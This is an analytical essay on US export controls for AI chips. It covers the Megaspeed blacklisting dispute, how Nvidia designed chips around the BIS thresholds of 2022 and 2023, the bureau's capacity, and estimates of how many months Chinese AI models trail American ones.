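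Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore rental company, bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* uses New York Times reporting to explain why it attracted suspicion. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its rules on firms with Chinese parents, a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and no experience of running data centres, yet it soon had Alibaba as its main customer and billions in financing. BIS began investigating in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

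On 13 November 2026, Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). An on-the-record account from a cabinet member is unusually good evidence of a dispute between departments, but it is weaker evidence about Commerce's motives because he was blaming a rival.

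Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion at least three times while Lutnick warned that it would start a trade war, according to The Business Times' *Who watches over Nvidia's chips?*. If that is right, even the president's approval did not settle the matter. The same article says that, by several counts, Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List for more than 13 months. That gap began around the time of Trump and Xi's October 2025 trade truce, so protecting the truce is a plausible motive.

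Commerce finally listed Megaspeed in late November 2026, after the dispute became public. Mast has since accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around the controls, an allegation the department rejects.

### Commerce's defence

Lutnick says he follows the White House's lead on China. That is a good answer to critics of the H200 sales, which Trump approved himself, but a weaker one on Megaspeed if Axios is right that Trump had approved a crackdown.

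The department also has a procedural explanation for the delay. It reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed at the Justice Department's request, and blacklisting a company can warn it that prosecutors are interested. Commerce did list Megaspeed before the Justice Department had finished, according to McGuire's account to ChinaTalk, but the investigation was already public by then, so the listing did not alert the company to it. The pause could explain much of the delay, depending on when it began.

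Commerce also points to its enforcement record. Export-control penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and the authorities charged more than 300 people and five companies, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026). These figures are evidence against the claim that the department gave up on enforcement. But they cover all export controls, and a few large settlements can multiply a year's penalties, so they do not show how hard the department pursued smuggled AI chips.

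There is also little evidence that Nvidia steered the Megaspeed investigation. Teter testified that Kessler referred him to BIS enforcement officials, and that when he asked them about the investigation, they replied that sharing information would be "highly unusual". An unnamed person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

Lutnick has yet to answer questions about this in public. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed that he is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*.

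### A Commerce rule that Commerce did not write

Two days after Bessent's complaint, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule that limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent abroad. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that the agencies were split on whether to issue the rule. Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden official, told ChinaTalk that the NSC had helped draft Commerce rules before. He thought the Treasury and the NSC were credited this time because Commerce had lost credibility and their names would make the rule look more likely to last. Commerce may equally have wanted to make clear that the rule was not its idea.

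The rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have started it well before the scandal. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, guesses that Commerce had been delaying it and that whoever leaked the Megaspeed story wanted to end the delay. Whether or not he is right, the government issued the rule soon after an outside event made it easier to act, as it did after the Taiwan crisis in 2022.

The new limit, equivalent to about 760 H100s per data centre, is also hard to reconcile with the H200 approvals. Months earlier, BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba, roughly a hundred times as much compute. The simpler explanation is that different departments were in charge, although one could also defend both decisions by arguing that rented data centres hold newer chips and are harder to police.

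Trade bargaining does not fully explain this rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. An administration that cared only about a deal would have held it back. However, Gewirtz noted that Trump had seemed unaware of the rule that week. Peter Harrell, another former Biden official, told ChinaTalk that Trump could still make the rule ineffective by telling BIS to grant licences freely.

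### Do departments hold fixed views?

A simple version of the bargaining model says that officials' positions follow from their jobs, so the Pentagon worries about weapons and Commerce about sales. The positions in the two disputes only partly fit:

| Body | 2021–22: how far to restrict chip sales | 2026: Megaspeed and rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| NSC | Wanted broad controls | Helped write the November rule |
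| Pentagon | Wanted broad controls | Wanted Megaspeed listed |
| State | Wanted broad controls | Wanted Megaspeed listed |
| Treasury | Wanted narrower controls | Wanted Megaspeed listed and helped write the rule |
| Trade Representative | Wanted narrower controls | Wanted Megaspeed listed |
| Commerce | Wanted narrower controls | Delayed the listing |

Commerce resisted tighter controls both times, as one would expect of the department closest to exporters. The Treasury and the Trade Representative changed sides. New leadership alone does not explain this, because all six bodies had new leaders by 2026 and the other four kept their positions.

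The departments were also deciding whether Chinese companies could buy the best chips openly in 2022, but whether to act against a suspected smuggler and limit rentals in 2026. As The Business Times points out, a person can support selling H200s to vetted buyers and still want Megaspeed on the blacklist. Bessent himself had defended the H20 sales in July 2025.

The Treasury may have wanted leverage over China throughout. In 2022 its officials thought selling chips would preserve that leverage. By 2026 Washington was using the controls as leverage in trade talks, and controls are of little use in a negotiation if China can get round them. This is speculation, and Bessent may just have wanted to take China policy away from Lutnick. Either way, knowing an official's department is not enough to predict their position.

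Commerce's record is more mixed than the table shows. Raimondo said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand," but she had supported extending the controls to more countries in 2023 and had pressed Japan and the Netherlands hard to tighten theirs.

### Can bargaining improve a policy?

Bargaining can improve a rule, because departments find faults in a plan by arguing over it. The Treasury made the NSC defend its forecast that China could not quickly replace American chips. In 2023 officials debated the speed limit for months, and Commerce's proposal made them decide whether a chip like the A800 was acceptable. They decided it was not, and the resulting rule was much closer to the theory behind the controls than the first one.

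Such testing depends on good information, which lobbying can distort. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On 3 December 2026 he told senators under oath that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Two days earlier, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he had said he was unfamiliar with the military uses of his products and would defer to the government. Officials who relied on his May 2025 statement would have underestimated the smuggling problem.

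US officials kept the 2022 plan secret so that China would not learn how much it would lose, but the secrecy limited what they could ask the engineers who knew how easily Nvidia could slow a chip's links. Nvidia had little reason to point out this weakness in the plan, though AMD's engineers or an outside specialist could have explained it.

Above all, testing a policy requires someone to weigh the arguments and decide. In the 2021–22 dispute, the Treasury made its case and Biden ruled against it, though his stated reason did not answer its objection. On Megaspeed, by Bessent's account, four departments agreed and Commerce still did not act for months. The Justice Department's request may have given Commerce a good reason to wait, but such a delay does not test a policy, because the department that writes the rules never has to win the argument.

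## Whether officials understood the chips they were restricting

BIS drew its 2022 limits closely around one product, Nvidia's A100. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit of 4,800. Its links to other A100s carry 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit BIS set for such connections. Whoever chose these numbers had studied Nvidia's data sheet. If officials misunderstood the chips, they must have misjudged which features matter for AI or how easily a designer could change them.

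### How Nvidia got under the 2022 limits

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both a limit on processing performance and a limit on the speed of its links to other chips. The link limit had a sensible purpose, since slow links hold up training. But a designer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below whichever limit required the smaller sacrifice, which for Nvidia was link speed.

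To bring the H100 under the speed limit, Nvidia would have had to give up 70 per cent of its speed. The links were much easier to cut. They come in units of 50 gigabytes a second, 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100, and Nvidia switched off all but eight. It sold the results as the A800 and the H800:

| Chip | TPP | Links to similar chips (gigabytes a second) | All links the rule counted |
|---|---|---|---|
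| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | 1,028 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 400 | 528 |

The last column adds the chip's connection to the rest of the server, because BIS counted every input and output except those to memory. (CSIS gives the H800's links as 300 gigabytes a second, but Nvidia's figure is 400.)

The slower links add little time to a job, as an example with invented times illustrates. Suppose a group of A100s spends 80 seconds calculating and 20 seconds exchanging data. On A800s the exchange takes one and a half times as long, so the job takes 110 seconds instead of 100. If H100s split their time the same way, H800s would need 125 seconds. Engineers can often reduce the delay by having the chips exchange data while they calculate. Either way, a Chinese company could legally buy an H800 much faster than the A100 Washington had just restricted.

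BIS had a reason to want a second condition. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022) told companies on the Commerce Department's behalf that officials had scoped the measures narrowly to spare ordinary trade. A speed limit alone would have caught Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale five days after the rule came out and has a TPP of about 5,300. The link test exempted it because it has no fast links to other chips.

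That explains why BIS had a link test but not why it chose 600 gigabytes a second. Any limit between about 65 and 460 would have exempted the games card and restricted the A800. In the same rule, BIS used 150 for a looser set of controls aimed at countries such as Iran and North Korea. If it had used 150 in the main test, Nvidia could have left the A800 only one of its 12 links. The exchange in the example would then have taken 240 seconds instead of 20, and the whole job would have taken more than three times as long.

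Nvidia also knew the two-part test six weeks before BIS published it. The letter it received on 26 August 2022 covered the A100, the H100 and any future chip that matched the A100 in both processing speed and chip-to-chip links. Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the rule. Kendler said the measures would "only apply to the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today", which suggests that officials were thinking about the products on the market rather than what Nvidia would make next.

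The drafters' own accounts point to an error. A year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that they had since "learned" that other chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". They probably would not have written that if they had knowingly accepted the A800, though an agency might prefer to describe a concession as a discovery. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that with anything this technical he would "love mulligans to get technical parameters right", using golf's term for a second try at a bad shot. He helped design the policy, so he has an interest in treating the fault as a detail. But he also wishes the bureau had used performance density from the start, which suggests a mistake, and he does not blame a compromise with other departments.

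CSIS goes further and attributes the gaps to "technocratic blind spots", but part of its evidence is wrong. It says manufacturers could sell chips with adjustable links and let buyers speed them up later, but BIS had covered any chip that was "programmable to have" links of 600 gigabytes a second. The drafters had anticipated that software could change a chip's link speed, but not that a company would permanently disable part of its own product.

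### The 2023 repair

Dropping the link test was enough to catch the A800 and the H800, since both were already over the speed limit. BIS added performance density (TPP per square millimetre) to stop chipmakers from splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones that each fall under that limit. If an H100 were split into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, and a buyer could connect the four with cables. But each would have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the new limit of 5.92. Splitting the H100 into ten would avoid the density limits, which apply only from a TPP of 1,600 upwards, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, but the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

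The full rule for data-centre chips had three levels:

| Treatment of sales to China | TPP and performance density |
|---|---|
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
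| Neither | Everything below these limits |

CSIS says BIS cut the threshold for total processing performance (TPP) from 4,800 to 1,600, but a chip with a TPP of 1,600 is covered only if it also has a high performance density. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, and let companies ship faster ones after giving notice. This protected gaming cards without exempting data-centre chips.

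The figures for three Nvidia chips show how closely the company worked to these limits:

| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,830 | 2,368 |
| Area (square millimetres) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Links to similar chips (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 900 | 900 |
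| Treatment under the 2023 rule | Licence | Licence | Neither |

BIS had again set a limit just below the A100, whose density is 2 per cent over it. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the lower limits, so it did not have to notify BIS. The H20's TPP is 1.3 per cent below 2,400, and its density is 9 per cent below 3.2. Density depends on the chip's size, and a chip with the same speed but smaller than 740 square millimetres would have required notice. Nvidia therefore used a chip as large as the H100 with most of its computing power disabled. It also restored the links to their full 900 gigabytes a second, because BIS no longer limited them.

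The revised rule worked fairly well for training. A company needs 6.7 H20s to match the speed of one H100. At rough prices of $25,000 for an H100 and $12,000 for an H20, the same computing power costs about 3.2 times as much. Buyers of the A800, by comparison, lost perhaps a tenth of their speed.

BIS also seems to have deliberately accepted some leakage. It described the chips in the middle level as ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems, so it knew that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It chose to monitor those chips rather than ban them, and to leave still weaker ones alone. Officials therefore seem to have accepted the H20's usefulness for training, but not the A800's. This conclusion does not extend to the H20's memory.

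### Why memory speed matters

A chip trains a model by working on large batches of text at once, which keeps its processor busy. When it runs a model, it produces one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the chip must read 70 gigabytes per token. An H100, which reads memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, can therefore produce at most 48 tokens a second, while an H20, at 4 terabytes a second, can produce at most 57.

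The processor is mostly idle in the meantime. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for more than 2,100 tokens. The H20 therefore generates a single user's answer about 19 per cent faster than the H100, despite having less than a sixth of its computing speed.

Companies avoid wasting the processor by serving many users together, since one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. In this example the H20's processor becomes the limit at about 37 users and the H100's at about 295, so the H100 produces tokens much faster with large groups. But the chip also stores notes on everything in each user's conversation, which users cannot share, and it rereads them for every new token. As the text gets longer, the chip spends more of its time reading memory and the H100's advantage shrinks.

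Reasoning models therefore made the H20 more valuable. Before answering, they generate intermediate working that often runs to thousands of tokens. Developers also train them by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts, so even training now involves generating a lot of text. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, eleven months after BIS set the limits that the H20 complied with.

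How weak the H20 looks depends on whether one measures processing speed or memory speed. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that the gap in processing speed between controlled and uncontrolled chips was 23.6-fold before Washington opened the way for H200 sales and 3.54-fold afterwards. The first figure matches a comparison of the H20 with Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. But the B300's memory is only about twice as fast as the H20's.

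### Could officials have seen the memory problem coming?

Officials knew that chips have links to memory, since they wrote an exception for those links into the 2022 test. The exception made sense in that test because the RTX 4090, a gaming card, has memory that runs at about one terabyte a second, and counting it would have pushed the card over the limit. But BIS set no limit on memory speed anywhere else in 2022 or 2023.

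BIS seems to have focused on raw speed because it was worried about who could build the most advanced models, and raw speed is a reasonable measure of that. In its 2023 rule, it headed its revision of the limits with the aim of ensuring that it controlled chips "for AI training". But the military uses it listed in the same document, such as recognising targets and helping commanders decide, mostly involve running a trained model. Some of those models would run on small chips in a vehicle or a missile, where the H20 is irrelevant. For the rest, the limits addressed only part of BIS's own argument.

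Reasoning models are only a partial excuse for this, because memory was already a well-known bottleneck. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory speed took more than three years to double. At those rates, the best chips would calculate about 18 times as fast after six years but read memory only about three and a half times as fast. Nvidia's public data sheets showed the same pattern in 2022. The H100 had 3.2 times the A100's TPP but only about 1.6 times its memory speed.

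BIS did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2024, and then only stacks sold on their own. Its main concern was that Huawei would build them into its own AI chips. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed legal. Reports that Washington was planning the HBM controls appeared in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models cannot have prompted the rule.

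The delay may partly reflect a compromise. South Korean companies made nine-tenths of the world's HBM, so restricting it meant extending American law to an ally's main export industry. That would have been harder to justify in 2022, when Washington was trying to win allies over. Buchanan, who wishes the government had restricted HBM sooner, doesn't offer this as an excuse.

The decision to leave the H20 unrestricted is harder to attribute to ignorance after 2023. Reports of the chip's specifications appeared in November 2023, within weeks of the new rule. In December, Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a control threshold to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The Biden administration did not restrict the H20 in its remaining 13 months in office. Officials may have thought the chip too slow to matter, a view that was defensible until autumn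 2024 but much less so afterwards.

The licence requirement that the Trump administration briefly enforced against the H20 in April 2025 also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. BIS had abandoned link speed as a criterion 18 months earlier, but now it alone could trigger the requirement. Since January 2026 the rules have explicitly used memory speed as well. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second. This time BIS set the limits to let a chip through, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory of 6 terabytes a second.

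### A few experts and a small bureau

Buchanan says that he and his White House colleagues had worked out their theory about compute by 2020, and that the hard part was getting the government to act. In one meeting, someone told him that he had the theory, "but what we're doing here is practice". BIS was responsible for turning the theory into a legal definition of a chip, and its record is weaker than that of Buchanan's group.

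One mistake was in how the 2022 rule measured speed. It told companies to multiply a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the operation, which it defined as the length of the longest input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. A chip that performs 200 trillion such operations a second would score 3,200, below the limit, if companies counted the inputs, and 6,400, above it, if they counted the output. BIS's worked example pointed to the lower figure, but companies complained that they couldn't be sure how to calculate the score. BIS agreed that the text was ambiguous, and in 2023 it based the score on the inputs alone.

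Other errors were drafting mistakes. The 2022 rule accidentally imposed a licence requirement on some computer technology for every country except Canada. In the 2023 rule, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed test for advanced chips, but the new limits in the same document left it out. A later rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) corrected "inadvertent errors" in the 2023 rules. Such mistakes are common in long regulations and do not show that anyone misunderstood AI, though they suggest that too few people had time to check the work.

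One company told BIS that the bureau "did not seem ready to advise the public" on the 2022 rule shortly after it came out. When someone at the October briefing asked for a technical contact who could explain the new terms, Kendler referred people to the written comment process. BIS replies that it trained its staff, published answers to common questions and had to move fast, because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

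To its credit, BIS had expected to get some things wrong. It issued the 2022 rule in interim form and asked whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for the chips. It received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. BIS lacked some of the expertise it needed, but by 2023 it was getting help from outside. It worked closely on the new definition with one of its technical advisory committees, which include specialists from companies. BIS says it consulted these committees before the first rule as well, though it has not said whether they saw the link test.

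### What BIS can afford to know

BIS has $235 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Nvidia spent about that much on research each week in the year to January 2025. Besides AI chips, the bureau has to cover machine tools, aircraft parts, encryption and much else. Buchanan calls it "chronically underfunded" and says the best argument against the controls, which he never heard anyone make, was that the government was not capable of enforcing them.

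For 2027, the administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS. Most of the new money would go to enforcement, though law firms' summaries of the request put the enforcement budget at between $255 million and $301 million. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS wants 290 more special agents and 57 more analysts, and plans to increase the number of export control officers stationed abroad from 25 to more than 65. The current 25 officers check all types of controlled goods worldwide.

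BIS also wants 38 specialised engineers, whose stated job would be to testify as expert witnesses in criminal trials. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that he also wanted "specialized engineers and technical experts" to help review licences and investigate supply chains, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Such experts might have noticed that Nvidia could disable its links. But agents would outnumber the engineers by more than seven to one, so the expansion would do more to catch smugglers than to improve the next set of limits.

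BIS's computer systems are another weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the bureau was struggling to check on exported chips, largely because of its small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully solve the problem. BIS's licence and shipping records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not which ones are in a given building today. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of serial numbers and owners, which BIS would have to create.

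In-person inspections do not always help either. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that after servers had gone illegally to China, the men replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers for an inspection. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who checked the serial numbers without an engineer's help might well have been fooled.

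Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the enforcement problem comes from the design of the controls as well as the budget. The rules assume that somebody can verify how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips or renting stronger ones. In Ansari's view, the 2022 and 2023 controls provided no way to do any of these things. The officials who wrote them may have understood the chips well and still relied on checks BIS could not carry out.

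### Who has left since 2025

A few long-serving civil servants held much of the bureau's knowledge. Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles* lists several who have left. Matthew Borman, one of the most influential export control officials for decades, joined a law firm. Kevin Kurland left in December 2025 after 28 years at the bureau, and Dan Clutch, a former acting head of export enforcement, moved to Caterpillar.

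The article is mainly about Elizabeth Cannon, whose departure received more attention but matters less here because her office dealt with Chinese cars, drones and software entering the United States, not with chip exports. Colleagues told reporters that senior officials had pressed her to leave, and Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat* adds that one of her deputies had gone on administrative leave the week before. A Commerce official said the office would continue to address security risks.

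Former employees have also described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Howard Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). This is weak evidence, because people who have left an organisation often think badly of whoever runs it. But the National Security Council has also lost much of its technical staff, so the White House group that designed the first controls has no obvious successor.

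The bureau may also be losing its best source of corrections. Powers (2026) points out in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is engaging less with industry than it used to. According to Mondaq, managers reportedly told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. BIS has good reasons to keep its distance from companies that want the rules loosened, but it has few engineers of its own and needs somebody to tell it when a definition doesn't work. In 2023, company engineers helped show it how to define the speed of a chip.

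### How long each gap stayed open

| Gap | Opened | Closed | Time open | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips with slower links (A800, H800) | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months | Error |
| Fast memory inside the H20 | October 2023 | April 2025 | 18 months | A focus on training, then a choice to leave the chip alone |
| HBM sold separately | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 months | Oversight, perhaps prolonged by concern for allies |
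| Chips rented abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months | Doubts about legal authority, or pressure from companies |

BIS closed a gap that was hard to understand faster than one that was easy to understand, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. It fixed the link test, which took real engineering knowledge to get right, in about a year. It took four times as long to deal with rented chips, although it takes no knowledge of chip design to see that a Chinese company can use a computer in Malaysia.

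BIS had also acknowledged that problem in its October 2023 rule, where it expressed concern about Chinese companies using data centres outside China and asked cloud providers what it should do. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November 2026 rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, but the rule came 37 months after BIS had asked for ideas.

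A staff shortage is a weak explanation for the delay in closing the rental gap. Between early December 2024 and mid-January 2025, the same small bureau issued the HBM controls, 140 additions to the Entity List, new rules for foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule's national ceilings would have narrowed the gap, so much of the delay came from the Trump administration's decision to abandon that rule rather than from slow drafting.

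The comment that prompted BIS to express its concern in 2023 also warned that Chinese developers could move their work to computers in the United States. The November 2026 rule still does not cover those computers.

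## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. If China had a tenth of America's compute, a simple version of the theory behind the controls would predict a delay of more than a year and a half. Chinese companies must therefore have more compute than that, or need less of it, or both.

### What the theory predicts

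If the compute behind leading models grows by a factor g each year and a rival always has 1/k as much, the rival matches the leader's present compute once its own has grown k-fold, which takes ln(k) ÷ ln(g) years. With k = 10 and g = 4, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 1.39, or 1.66 years, about 20 months. Halving the rival's compute would add only six months to the lag.

Fourfold annual growth in training compute is consistent with recent models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in early 2023 and that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ in mid-2025. That is 24 times as much in 28 months, or 3.9 times a year, although Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative.

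The formula treats k as fixed, but the controls took effect gradually. Chinese companies kept the chips they already had and could legally buy the H800 until October 2023. If they had as much compute as American companies then, and their compute grew 2.5-fold a year while American compute grew fourfold, they would have about a quarter as much by late 2026. The delay would then be 12 months, growing by four months a year.

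It also assumes that both sides use compute equally well, spend the same share of it on their best models and learn nothing from each other. Better algorithms shorten the delay even if both sides get them at the same time, because matching the leader's old models now takes less compute than training them did. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, which is in line with past estimates, effective compute grows by 4 × 3, or 12 times a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute then trails by ln(10) ÷ ln(12) years, or 11 months.

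### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and proprietary models available to the public. It measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached an open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the estimate depends on the date of measurement.

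In Epoch AI's index data through December 2025, every leading model since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models of any nationality have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. They describe this gap as similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so models a few months apart can still differ noticeably.

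The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier Chinese models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

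The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. Its method, taken from school examinations, estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model matched an American model from December overall, and one from February in cybersecurity.

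| Evaluation | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
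| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | 3 |

### Why public models can mislead

Most of these comparisons measure from the date an American company releases a model, which may be long after it finished training. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. A comparison that counts only publicly available models would omit Mythos Preview and understate the American lead. Chinese companies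 may hold models back too, but those that depend on open releases to win users have less reason to wait.

The choice of test matters as much. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. CAISI included tests whose questions are not public, and DeepSeek's model did worse on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, even unintentionally. Poor hosting can also make an open model look worse than it is, although CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own rented chips and checked that it could reproduce one of the company's scores.

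The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese AI while CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the six-month American lead it found in July was less flattering to American companies than the eight-month lead it found in May.

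Two models can score almost the same on a test of everyday questions even when one is much better at long, difficult tasks. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today (2026). But in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models averaged 20 attacks that took full control of the target program, while Kimi K3 had none.

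An estimate of four to eight months therefore seems more credible than three months or the claim that the gap has closed. There is little sign that the gap has widened steadily since 2022. One would expect it to have done so if China's compute had kept falling further behind and nothing else had changed.

### How much compute that implies

The formula can also estimate China's compute from the length of the delay. With fourfold annual growth and no allowance for better algorithms, an eight-month delay would mean that China had 40 per cent of America's compute, and a three-month delay about 70 per cent. Both figures are hard to believe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey by Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the identified capacity and China 15 per cent, a fifth as much. The survey counted machines by location, so Chinese companies, some of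 which rented chips abroad, had the use of somewhat more than 15 per cent.

Progress in algorithms largely reconciles a large American advantage in chips with a gap of several months in AI capability. If effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows 12-fold a year, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute should trail by just under eight months, close to what CAISI measured. The close match is partly luck, because the threefold improvement assumed for algorithms is a rough guess. Still, critics cannot infer from the gap alone that the controls left China's compute intact.

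Individual models fit the formula less well. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, took about 16 times as many. The formula gives a delay of 24 months, or 13 allowing for better algorithms, but OpenAI first reached Kimi's score with o3, only seven months before Kimi's release. Grok 4 may have used 120 times as much compute as Kimi and scored barely two points higher. Presumably, either xAI used its compute inefficiently or Epoch's estimate is too high.

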